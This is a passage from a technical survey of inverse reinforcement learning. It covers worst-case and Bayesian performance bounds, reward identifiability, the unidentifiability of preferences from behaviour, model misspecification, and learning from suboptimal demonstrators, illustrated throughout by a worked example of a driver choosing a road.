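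Another cautious rule maximises the worst-case return instead of minimising the worst-case loss. The textbook *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example in which this rule also leads to a fifty-fifty choice. The rule would be useless for the driver, because both places might be worth nothing, which makes every policy's worst-case return zero. But minimising the worst-case loss requires a limit on the size of the rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that without such a limit, in some problems every policy has an infinite worst-case loss.

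The difficulty of the calculation depends on the data and the task. Lazzati and Metelli provide an efficient algorithm for the narrower question of how much better one given policy is than another. Besbes and colleagues solve a version with a hidden list of weights, where the weights that fit the data form a cone. The best rule is to find the narrowest circular cone containing these weights and plan as if its axis were the true weights. If the angle between the axis and the edge is $\alpha$, up to 90 degrees, the worst-case loss on a new task is $\sin\alpha$, on a scale where the maximum is 1. This loss is 0.5 at 30 degrees and about 0.1 at 6 degrees.

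Besbes and colleagues show that if the learner repeats this rule on every task, an adversary can choose tasks so that the learner loses a significant amount each time and still learns almost nothing from the expert's choices. Their algorithm avoids this by replacing the cone with a more regular one that contains it, so that the learner always gains useful information when its loss is large.

One application starts from an imperfect reward instead of demonstrations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against the worst reward that still correlates with the imperfect one and reports better worst-case performance than an earlier method.

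### Giving less weight to unlikely rewards

The worst compatible reward may be very implausible. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use probabilities to avoid planning around such rewards. They start from a uniform prior over feature weights whose absolute values add up to 1. They assume a Boltzmann expert, whose action probabilities are proportional to $e^{c\,Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the action's optimal value and $c$ measures how reliably she picks good actions. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, which is the probability of each reward given the demonstrations. To evaluate a policy, the method goes through these steps:

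1. Draw N rewards from the posterior.
2. For each one, compute the policy loss, which is the best possible return minus the policy's return.
3. Sort the losses and report one near the top, chosen so that with 95% confidence at least 95% of the posterior lies below it.

With 1,000 independent samples, step 3 reports the 961st smallest loss. But the samples come from a Markov chain, in which neighbouring samples resemble each other, so the true confidence may be lower.

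Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grids of 81 cells with eight types of terrain. After one demonstration, the bound exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average and held in 98% of trials. Syed and Schapire's bound, converted into a limit on the loss, exceeded the true loss by 143, although no policy in these grids can lose more than 10. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to become as tight as the first bound was after one.

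A driving-simulator experiment compared three policies after a single demonstration of safe driving with random lane changes. The worst-case bound in the table assumes the reward that most penalises any difference in features between the policy and the demonstration.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | Probabilistic bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
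| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the only safe driver as the most dangerous of the three. This driver keeps to one lane while the demonstrator used several, and the bound allows for a reward that depends only on lanes. Such a reward wouldn't explain why the demonstrator avoided collisions, so it has a low posterior probability and hardly affects the probabilistic bound.

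This bound gives a weaker guarantee than the others because up to 5% of the posterior may imply a larger loss. It also depends on $c$. When the expert acted at random 20% of the time, setting $c$ to 50 treated her errors as deliberate, and the bound often fell below the true loss. Values between 1 and 10 worked well, but Brown and Niekum had no method for choosing $c$ from a few demonstrations. The bound also takes a lot of computation, because it requires solving the decision problem again for every sampled reward.

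A learner can also use the posterior to choose its policy. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) maximises a mixture of the average return and the average return in the worst cases, and lets the user set how much risk to accept. A later version, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), can measure return relative to the demonstrator's. The learner then tends to imitate her where the posterior is uncertain, and can outperform her where the posterior leaves little doubt about what is good or bad.

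## Does a bound on one target say anything about the other?

Some of the results so far bound the performance gap, and others bound the error in the reward. A learner would need much less data if one bound implied the other. A tight enough bound on the reward error does imply a small performance gap, because a learner that optimises a reward close enough to the expert's loses little return. But a small performance gap doesn't imply a small reward error. For example, a learner that rewards only turning left at the fork matches the driver's return exactly, even though the driver cares about the beach.

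### From a close reward to a good policy

Suppose an estimated reward $\hat{r}$ differs from the expert's by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, action and step. The return of any policy over H steps then differs by at most $H\varepsilon$ between the two rewards. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for $r^E$ and $\hat{\pi}$ one for $\hat{r}$. Then

$$J(\pi^*, r^E) \;\leq\; J(\pi^*, \hat{r}) + H\varepsilon \;\leq\; J(\hat{\pi}, \hat{r}) + H\varepsilon \;\leq\; J(\hat{\pi}, r^E) + 2H\varepsilon.$$

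The first and last steps replace one reward with the other, and the middle step holds because $\hat{\pi}$ is optimal for $\hat{r}$. The learner therefore loses at most $2H\varepsilon$. Metelli and colleagues prove this bound for every starting state and step, and for every optimal policy of $\hat{r}$.

The bound is nearly tight. Suppose the driver can spend 20 hours in one of two towns. Her reward is 0.19 per hour in the first and zero in the second. A learner that undervalues the first town by 0.1 per hour and overvalues the second by 0.1 will choose the second and lose 3.8, while the bound is 4. The bound grows with H, but so does the range of possible returns, which can be as wide as 2H when rewards lie between −1 and 1. An error of 0.1 in the reward therefore reduces the return by at most a tenth of that range, whatever the horizon.

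The argument works under any dynamics, as long as both policies act under the same ones, so a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's at every entry also has a transfer error of at most $2H\varepsilon$. A learner that could find such a reward would meet all three measures of success.

The theorem of Metelli and colleagues concerns sets of rewards, so it doesn't guarantee such a reward. If the estimated feasible set lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, every feasible reward has a counterpart in the estimated set whose optimal policies lose at most $2H\varepsilon$. This includes the driver's own reward, but the theorem doesn't identify its counterpart.

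This problem remains even with a perfect estimate of the set, because the set still contains the zero reward. A learner that picks the zero reward and turns right loses 0.6 of the driver's true return. This is consistent with the theorem, because the zero reward is its own partner and a driver who had that reward would lose nothing. Metelli and colleagues list as an open question how their guarantee relates to one for a single selected reward.

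### Choosing a reward that is safe to use

Lazzati and colleagues consider three rules for choosing a reward and find that none is enough. The most permissive rule accepts any reward for which the expert's policy is nearly optimal. A stricter rule accepts only rewards in the feasible set, which still includes the zero reward. The strictest also requires the expert's policy to be the only optimal one.

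The strictest rule fails because planning algorithms usually find only approximately optimal policies. Suppose the learner chooses a reward of 0.01 for each beach hour. Turning left is then the only optimal choice, with a return of 0.016 compared with 0.01 for turning right. But a planner that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may turn right.

A sufficient condition is that every policy the planner might return visits states and takes actions about as often as the expert. Let $\mu_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the loss is at most

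$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} \left| \mu_h^{\pi}(s,a) - \mu_h^{\pi^E}(s,a) \right|.$$

The reward of 1 for turning left meets this condition. A policy within 0.1 of optimal under that reward must turn left at least nine times in ten, so the sum is at most 0.32 and the true loss is at most 0.06. The same reward also leads the learner into the roadworks when conditions change. The condition ensures that anyone who optimises the reward behaves like the expert, which limits the performance gap but not the transfer error.

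### Why overestimates do more damage

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* gives a different condition, which allows large errors as long as they are in the safe direction. Zhao and colleagues call it monotonicity: the estimated reward must never exceed the true one. Suppose this holds, the expert is optimal, and her policy's return under the two rewards differs by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\varepsilon'$ be the planner's error. Then

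$$J(\hat{\pi}, r^E) \;\geq\; J(\hat{\pi}, \hat{r}) \;\geq\; J(\pi^E, \hat{r}) - \varepsilon' \;\geq\; J(\pi^E, r^E) - \varepsilon - \varepsilon'.$$

The first step uses monotonicity, and the others use the accuracy of the planner and of the estimate for the expert's policy. Together they show that the learner loses at most $\varepsilon + \varepsilon'$. The bound has no factor of H because $\varepsilon$ already measures an error in return. The theorem also allows a reference policy that is only within $\bar{\varepsilon}$ of optimal, which adds $2\bar{\varepsilon}$ to the bound.

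The estimate has to be accurate for only one policy, and may be far too low for every other policy. Suppose a learner estimates the driver's reward correctly, except that it assigns 1 to turning right instead of 0. The driver never turns right, so her return is the same under both rewards. But under the estimate, turning right returns 2 and turning left returns 1.6, so the learner turns right and loses 0.6 in true return. If it had assigned −1 to turning right, it would have turned left and lost nothing.

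Zhao and colleagues describe monotonicity as necessary, but some overestimates are harmless. If the learner assigned 0.3 to turning right, for example, it would expect a return of 1.3 and still turn left. Without monotonicity, the guarantee no longer covers every estimate that is accurate on the expert's policy.

The penalty that their algorithms subtract ensures monotonicity, but only relative to the reward with the same value function $V$ and shortfall $L$. Demonstrations don't reveal which pair $(V, L)$ belongs to the expert. The guarantee therefore has the same limitation as the one for sets, because it applies to a learner that picks the right pair but provides no way to find that pair.

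### When imitating the expert also recovers her reward

The two targets are more closely related if the expert is soft-optimal. Let $J^\beta$ be the return including the bonus for randomness, $\pi_r$ the soft-optimal policy for reward $r$, and $P^\pi$ the probabilities that policy $\pi$ gives to whole trajectories. In *Fast Rates*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that

$$J^\beta(\pi_r, r) - J^\beta(\pi^E, r) = \beta\, D_{KL}\!\left(P^{\pi^E} \,\|\, P^{\pi_r}\right), \qquad D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_\tau P(\tau) \ln \frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}.$$

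The left side is how far the expert would fall short of the optimum if $r$ were her reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the right measures how badly the policy for $r$ predicts her trajectories. For example, a driver with $\beta$ = 1 who turns left nine times in ten gets a bonus of 0.325. Under a constant reward, her best policy would be to toss a coin, which gives a bonus of 0.693. Her shortfall is 0.368, which is also the divergence between her choices and a coin toss.

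Lazzati and colleagues suggest extending the compatibility score to soft-optimal experts by adding the bonus to both returns. By the equation above, the extended score equals the divergence, so a reward scores well exactly when its policy predicts the expert well.

The main theorem of *Fast Rates* turns this relationship into a bound on the reward. It makes the following assumptions:

- The learner can compute the optimal return for any candidate reward, which requires knowing the dynamics.
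- The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with limits on the length of the weight vector and of the vector of feature totals.
- Every change in the weights changes the soft-optimal policy's trajectories.

Let $\theta^E$ be the expert's weights and $\hat{\theta}$ the weights under which her demonstrations fall least short of the optimum. Let $I_P$ be the matrix of second derivatives that Villin and colleagues use to choose environments. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest value of $v^\top I_P\, v$, which shows how strongly behaviour responds to a change $v$ in the weights, over all changes of length 1. If the expert is soft-optimal for some weights in the class and $n$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

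$$(\hat{\theta} - \theta^E)^\top I_P\, (\hat{\theta} - \theta^E) \;\leq\; c_1 \left( \frac{d_\star \ln(1/\delta)}{n} + \frac{B_\phi^2 \ln^2(1/\delta)}{\lambda n^2} \right).$$

Here $c_1$ is an unspecified constant, $B_\phi$ is the limit on the feature totals, and $d_\star$ is the effective dimension, which equals $\beta d$ if the dynamics are deterministic.

The left side is the squared error in the weights, with each direction counted according to how much it affects behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this the error in the Hessian norm. Divided by $\beta$, it equals, up to constant factors, both the divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's and the squared Hellinger distance used in the analysis of cloning. These measures of imitation error and the squared error in the weights therefore shrink together, in proportion to $1/n$, so halving the error in the weights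 takes about four times as many demonstrations.

A second theorem shows that no method can do much better when the dynamics are deterministic. It applies to any region of possible weights, however small, around a point where every change in the weights affects behaviour. Once $n$ is large enough, every estimator has a squared error of at least $c_2\,\beta d/n$ with probability at least 1/2 for some expert in that region, so knowing the expert's weights approximately in advance doesn't improve the rate.

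### What the shared bound leaves out

A change in the reward that leaves behaviour unchanged has a Hessian norm of zero, so neither imitation nor the norm can reveal such an error. At the fork, the driver's hours at the beach and in the jam always add up to two. If the features are these two totals, raising both weights by the same amount doesn't change behaviour, which violates the theorem's third assumption. The designer can drop one feature, or apply the theorem only to the difference between the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two sets of weights produce the same trajectories exactly when their difference lies in a direction of zero curvature, and that these directions are the same for all weights.

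Directions with little curvature also cause problems. Suppose a driver with $\beta$ = 1 chooses once between two roads, and the only weight is the difference between the two roads' rewards. The table shows typical errors after 100,000 observed choices.

| How often she takes the better road | True difference in reward | Curvature | Squared error in the Hessian norm | Error in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
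| 80% | 1.39 | 0.16 | 0.00001 | 0.008 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

The learner imitates both drivers equally well by the theorem's measure, but its error about the second driver's reward is more than ten times as large. Without a toll, this error changes the learner's choices by about 0.01 percentage points. If a toll of 6.91 on the better road made the two roads equally good, the same error would change the learner's choices by 2.5 percentage points.

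Low curvature also increases the number of demonstrations required for the theorem to apply, which grows at least as fast as $1/\lambda$. If one road is worth 20 more than the other, the curvature is about two billionths. The theorem then requires about 1.5 billion choices for 95% confidence, multiplied by another unspecified constant.

Random dynamics increase the effective dimension. Suppose the driver at the original fork turns left nine times in ten and the only feature is hours at the beach. The method estimates her weight by matching her average beach hours, which depend heavily on whether the road was clear, so the effective dimension is about 22 instead of 1. A learner that fitted the weight to her turns by maximum likelihood would avoid the noise from road conditions and need only about 1/22 as many demonstrations for the same accuracy.

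In larger problems, however, maximum likelihood estimation can be non-convex when the dynamics are random, so the best weights may be hard to find. The optimisation problem in *Fast Rates* is always convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method is both computationally practical and as accurate as possible with random dynamics. With deterministic dynamics, the two methods give the same answer, so this difficulty disappears.

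### Environment samples are not human demonstrations

The lower bound for the feasible set, of order $H^3SA(\ln(1/\delta) + S)/\varepsilon^2$, counts only environment samples, not the demonstrations that people must provide.

The difference is especially large for language models. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), the next state is the same text with that token appended. This transition is known and deterministic, so the learner needs no environment samples. The lower bound doesn't apply, because its hard cases all depend on unknown transition probabilities. If it did apply, the required number of samples would be nearly 200 digits long even for texts of 20 tokens, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ such texts. However, the transition is known only when the model itself adds the token. If a user replies or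 the model calls a tool, the learner may again have to estimate what happens next.

The amount of expert data a learner needs depends on what it must learn. Recovering the exact feasible set can require an expert query in every state, as in the example with a million road junctions. Scoring rewards by compatibility requires much less data. For a single candidate, $8H^2\ln(4/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations are enough, and for $N$ candidates the 4 in the logarithm becomes $4N$. With $H = 20$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 14,000 demonstrations for one candidate and 36,000 for a thousand.

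For infinitely many candidate rewards, Lazzati and colleagues use the fact that the error is always largest at a reward whose entries are all 1 or −1. There are $2^{SAH}$ such rewards, and with 100 states and four actions, covering them all raises the bound to about 18 million demonstrations. For language models, where S is enormous, the same argument gives a useful bound only if the designer narrows the set of candidates. With $d$ features at each step, the upper bound grows with $H^3d$ instead of $H^3SA$.

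### Good imitation is weak evidence about goals

A learner that needs only a few demonstrations to imitate an expert well has not necessarily understood what she wants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show why by proving that cloning with the logarithmic loss over a class of policies is equivalent to their method of inverse reinforcement learning over the rewards $\beta \log \pi$, where $\pi$ ranges over the same class. The equivalence holds for finite data and random dynamics, provided the log-probabilities are bounded.

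A language model trained to predict the tokens in a set of demonstrations also solves an inverse reinforcement learning problem. But the reward it finds is only the logarithm of its own policy, so that reward adds no information about what the demonstrators wanted.

A second equivalence holds for a class of rewards when the dynamics are deterministic. Fitting a reward from the class then gives the same result as behavioral cloning over the soft-optimal policies for those rewards. The training objective and the data can therefore be identical in the two cases, but the assumption about which rewards are possible differs.

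If the class of rewards is small and each reward in it produces different behaviour, good imitation reveals the weights. But a good fit can't justify the choice of class, because the log-policy rewards can fit at least as well. Anyone who claims that a model has learned a person's goals therefore needs evidence for the class, such as correct predictions of that person's behaviour in a second environment.

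### An ambiguous reward can still be useful

Inverse reinforcement learning can be useful even when the reward is not identifiable. Every reward that fits a soft-optimal expert gives the same differences in return between policies in the expert's environment. In some new tasks, the same action is also best under all of these rewards.

Demonstrations can also test a reward that someone wrote by hand. Lazzati and colleagues propose their classification approach partly because people often want to know in practice whether a particular reward represents an expert's preferences. Suppose a designer proposes a reward of 1 for each hour in the jam. If the driver always turns left, her return under this reward is 0.4, while turning right would return 1. The reward's score is the difference, 0.6, so a learner with a threshold of 0.1 rejects it without needing to know her actual reward.

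This test requires knowing where the right road leads. If the only data are the driver's own trips, even infinitely many trips don't determine the score. In this offline setting, Lazzati and colleagues compute the lowest and highest scores consistent with the recorded transitions. For a reward of 1 per beach hour, the score ranges from 0, if the right road never leads to the beach, to 0.4, if it always does. For the jam reward, it ranges from 0 to 1.6.

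A learner can safely accept a reward whose highest possible score is below the threshold and reject one whose lowest possible score is above it. Here the beach reward and the jam reward both remain undecided. A reward of 1 for turning right and −1 for turning left, with nothing for later hours, scores 2 wherever the right road leads, so the learner can reject it immediately. To decide on the beach and jam rewards, someone has to drive the right-hand road often enough to learn that it reaches the beach half the time. This narrows the scores to 0 for the beach reward and 0.6 for the jam reward.

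### An accurate reward model can be unsafe to optimise

Whether an accurate reward model is safe to optimise depends on where it is accurate. If its error is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the loss from optimising it is at most $2H\varepsilon$. But developers usually measure a model's average error on a dataset, which gives a much weaker guarantee.

Suppose that each hour a soft-optimal driver goes either to a beach, worth 0.6 to her, or to a quarry, worth −1. She goes to the quarry one hour in a thousand. A learned reward has the correct value for the beach but a value of 1 for the quarry, so its average error on her data is 0.002 per hour. A learner that optimises this reward for 20 hours spends all of them at the quarry and earns a true reward of −20, about 32 less than the driver would. Measuring the average error more precisely wouldn't help, because 0.002 is already correct.

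The same swapping of rewards as before shows what determines the loss. Let $\bar{\varepsilon}$ be the average error per step on the expert's data. Suppose the learner's policy visits no state and action more than $C$ times as often as she does. Then it falls short of her return by at most

$$(1 + C)\,H\,\bar{\varepsilon}.$$

For the learner at the quarry, $C$ = 1,000 and the bound is about 40. If the designer kept the learner from visiting any place more than five times as often as the driver does, the bound would be 0.24. But the learner could then no longer depart far from her behaviour, even where that would be an improvement.

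In the expert's environment, a reward that correctly predicted every policy's return would need no such limit, but Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee finding one from the expert's policy and the dynamics alone. If another policy visits entirely different states, its return could be 0 or H and the expert would still act the same way, so any single estimate of it can be wrong by at least H/2. Zhao and colleagues' online guarantee covers every policy, but it doesn't contradict this result because it compares rewards built from the same pair $(V, L)$.

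Penalizing the estimated reward where data are scarce can also protect the learner. A penalty of 2 would lower the quarry's estimated reward to its true value of −1, and the learner would stay at the beach.

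## What happens to each guarantee when the demonstrator is not optimal?

Suppose the driver at the fork likes the beach but always turns right out of habit, which earns her 1 instead of 1.6. A learner that copies her exactly has a performance gap of zero, yet it still falls short of the best possible return:

$$J(\pi^*, r^E) - J(\hat{\pi}, r^E) = \left[J(\pi^*, r^E) - J(\pi^E, r^E)\right] + \left[J(\pi^E, r^E) - J(\hat{\pi}, r^E)\right].$$

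Bounds on the performance gap limit only the second bracket. Many of them don't assume anything about why the expert acts as she does, so the bound for cloning, for example, is the same whether she is optimal or careless. But the first bracket, 0.6 here, is the loss from her own mistake, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. Syed and Schapire's game avoids part of this loss only because the designer specifies in advance which features are good.

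A learner that infers a reward has to assume how the driver's actions relate to what she wants. If it assumes that she is optimal, it will conclude that she likes the jam at least as much as the beach. This does no further harm at the original fork, since a learner that wants to reach the jam also turns right. But if a third road opens that always leads to the jam, the learner that copied her still turns right and earns 1, while the learner that rewards hours spent in the jam takes the new road and earns nothing.

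Whether this matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and Abate note that a reward used for imitation doesn't have to match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as it helps the learner imitate her. The reward does have to match her intentions if it is used to understand what she wants.

### Separating goals from mistakes

A learner might try to infer the driver's habits and biases along with her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward $r$ and a planner $f$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and biases. They assume the learner already knows her policy $\pi$ in every state, so a pair $(f, r)$ fits her behaviour if $f(r) = \pi$.

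For any reward at all, some planner fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return $\pi$. Here are four pairs that fit a driver who always turns left:

| Planner | Reward | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns her policy | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing and turns left by reflex |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others | She is perfectly rational and wants only to turn left |
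| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others | She hates turning left and always does what she hates |
| Her real planner, reversed | Her real reward, reversed | She hates the beach and is bad at avoiding it |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. In the reversed pair, the planner flips the sign of any reward before planning, which cancels the flipped sign of the reward. The reversed pair therefore predicts the same behaviour as the real pair in every environment, so watching the driver in more places doesn't help tell them apart.

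The possible losses are large. Suppose the learner knows only that the driver's reward is either 1 per beach hour and −1 per jam hour, or the reverse. Either turn could lose 1.2, and choosing by coin toss loses 0.6 on average under either reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that if every reward remains possible, no policy can guarantee a loss below half of the largest possible one.

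Scientists often choose between hypotheses that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying a planner to a reward takes very little code, so any pair that fits already contains a program for the policy. No such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
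2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, which are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
3. A pair that people would find reasonable contains more information than the policy, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine.

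The first two steps follow almost directly if the programming language can express these operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that a person may change her mind when someone argues with her. But the problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture, because reversing both signs takes only a few symbols, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the real one.

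In other sciences, this kind of ambiguity is often harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories make identical predictions, anyone who only wants predictions can use either. But the ambiguity matters for a learner that acts on a person's reward, because maximising the reward and maximising its negative lead to opposite actions.

The shortest program for a person's behaviour may well compute something like her goals along the way, but the argument shows that the learner can't use the program's length to decide which part to call the reward.

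### Adding assumptions or other data

People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which goals are likely.

Even a weak normative assumption can help. If the learner assumes that the driver does better than a coin toss, it can reject the reversed pair, because with a reward of −1 for each beach hour, turning left returns −1.6 and tossing a coin returns −1.3. But the reward for turning left still passes this test, so the learner needs further assumptions to reject it. Treating the expert as optimal or soft-optimal is a much stronger normative assumption.

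Another option is to look at how a person reaches her decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and believe she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he has the better cards. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and calling fits both. One version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Someone who could read her algorithm could tell the two apart if they knew what its variables stood for, but that is itself hard to find out for a human brain.

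A learner can also fit the planner to data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this by training a differentiable planner, one that gradient descent can adjust to match the demonstrator. The rewards it inferred were sometimes better than those inferred by assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planner with a differentiable one reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method of this kind that starts from a noisily rational planner, which is again a normative assumption.

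### Which wrong models still give a usable reward

No simple model describes people exactly, so it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. Assuming the wrong temperature does little harm, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. For the soft-optimal driver who heads for the beach four times in five, a learner that assumes a temperature of 2 instead of 1 infers a state-based reward of 3.08 instead of 1.54 for each beach hour, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the soft-optimal and Boltzmann models both preserve this ranking under any error in the temperature, but under no other error.

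If the learner needs only the optimal policies and not the whole ranking, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more deviation. The expert must take every action with some probability and the optimal ones most often, but the exact probabilities don't matter. For example, a driver might take the better of two roads 60% of the time, however much better it is. No Boltzmann expert behaves like this, but the learner would still identify the better road. The condition allows for random slips but not for strong habits, such as usually turning right even when the better road is on the left, while the model of a strictly optimal expert allows for no errors.

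A wrong discount factor can do much more damage. If the driver's discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.91, the learner's reward may contain a shaping term that cancels at 0.91 but not at 0.9. One such term gives 910 for driving to town, −90 for each hour of staying there and −1,000 for driving back. It adds 910 − 0.91 × 90/0.09 = 0 to the value of moving to town for good at 0.91, but 910 − 0.9 × 90/0.1 = 100 at 0.9. Staying at the beach forever is worth only about 15, so anyone who optimised this reward with the correct discount factor would move to town.

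In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that this can happen however close the two discount factors are, unless actions do not affect where the expert goes. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, using the same kind of distance as in their work on transfer. With a wrong discount factor, none of the three standard models guarantees a distance below 0.5, at which two rewards have almost nothing in common. The same holds for slightly wrong dynamics if rewards can depend on the next state. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a learner is unlikely to get the discount factor exactly right.

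Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. Two soft-optimal drivers, one who likes the beach very slightly and one who dislikes it very slightly, behave almost identically but rank policies in opposite orders.

These theorems concern the worst case among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. If the learner knows that the reward depends only on the state, then assuming 0.91 instead of 0.9 changes its estimate for each beach hour from 1.54 to 1.52, a harmless difference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but this only works if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

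*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, for a finite dataset, a small error in the assumed model of the person can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under additional assumptions, however, the error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the assumed and true models. Skalse and Abate object that this analysis requires a single best-fitting reward, and that many of its results need a technical condition that may not hold in typical problems. Like Arora and Doshi, they also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards.

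Experiments with simulated people suggest that the learner's model of the expert matters more than which bias the expert has. In *Human irrationality* (2021), when the learner knew the bias, some biases helped it infer the reward and others hindered it. Wrongly assuming a Boltzmann expert hurt inference far more than the differences between biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead for her to consider. The learner assumes that she compared the two and concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

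### What a less skilled driver adds

Imperfect demonstrators can also provide information that an optimal one doesn't. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of a racing team that can watch test drivers and newcomers as well as professionals. They assume that the learner observes one optimal expert and several imperfect ones, and that for each imperfect expert it knows a limit $\xi$ on how much return she loses from any state.

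Suppose the driver always turns left, her brother always turns right, and the learner is given that his choice earns at most 0.6 less than hers under her reward. If an hour at the beach is worth $b$ and an hour in the jam is worth $j$, turning left earns $0.6(b - j)$ more than turning right. Her choice implies that $b - j$ is at least 0, and the limit on his loss implies that it is at most 1. Without that limit, rewards between −1 and 1 would allow it to be as large as 2.

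In general, let $L(s,a)$ be how far an action falls short of the optimal expert's choice, as in the explicit form of the feasible set. Following the imperfect expert from any starting state, the reward must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t L(s_t, a_t)\right] \leq \xi.$$

Only actions that the imperfect expert takes and the optimal expert never takes contribute to this sum. If the two always acted the same way, observing the imperfect expert would add no information. The imperfect expert is most informative when it acts very differently from the optimal one but loses little reward by doing so.

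The zero reward remains feasible, but a lower limit on the loss would exclude it. Lazzati and colleagues study a single imperfect expert whose loss lies in a known range. If the learner knows that the brother loses between 0.3 and 0.6, then $b - j$ must lie between 0.5 and 1, even if the learner has never seen his sister drive. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, needs environment samples at the same rate as for an optimal expert.

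Learning the smaller feasible set requires more data from people. Let $\pi_{\min}$ be the smallest probability with which the imperfect experts take any of the actions they use, and let $q = \xi/\pi_{\min}$ for the largest $\xi$. Poiani and colleagues prove that when $q$ is below 1, the learner needs in the worst case on the order of

$$\frac{q^2 S \ln(1/\delta)}{\pi_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

queries to each imperfect expert. With 100 states, $\xi$ = 0.05, $\pi_{\min}$ = 0.1, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 and $\delta$ = 0.05, this is about 75,000 queries, times an unspecified constant. For an imperfect expert, the learner has to know how often she takes each action and not just which ones she takes, because a mistake that she makes one time in ten can be ten times as bad as one she makes every time. Uniform sampling achieves the optimal rate, up to logarithms, if $q$ is at most 1.

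### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do not assume an optimal expert. Each demonstrator $k$ has a declared level $\varepsilon_k$, the most return she is supposed to lose. The learner keeps every reward under which all demonstrators stay within their levels. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require the entries of a reward to be non-negative and sum to 1, and use occupancy measures that also sum to 1.

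Let $d^*$ be the occupancy measure of a truly optimal policy and $d_k$ that of demonstrator $k$. Let $\ell(r, d)$ be how much return an occupancy measure $d$ loses under reward $r$, compared with the best possible. Kim and colleagues measure success by the largest loss $\ell(r, d^*)$ over all the rewards that the learner keeps. If it is zero, the truly optimal policy is optimal under all of these rewards. They prove two bounds on this largest loss, both assuming that the declared levels don't exclude any reward the learner is trying to recover.

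One bound applies if some weighted average $d$ of the demonstrators' occupancy measures is close to $d^*$. If $\varepsilon$ is the average of their levels with the same weights, the largest loss is at most

$$\lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \varepsilon.$$

The average loses at most $\varepsilon$ under any reward that the learner keeps. No entry of the reward exceeds 1, so replacing $d$ with $d^*$ changes the return by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.

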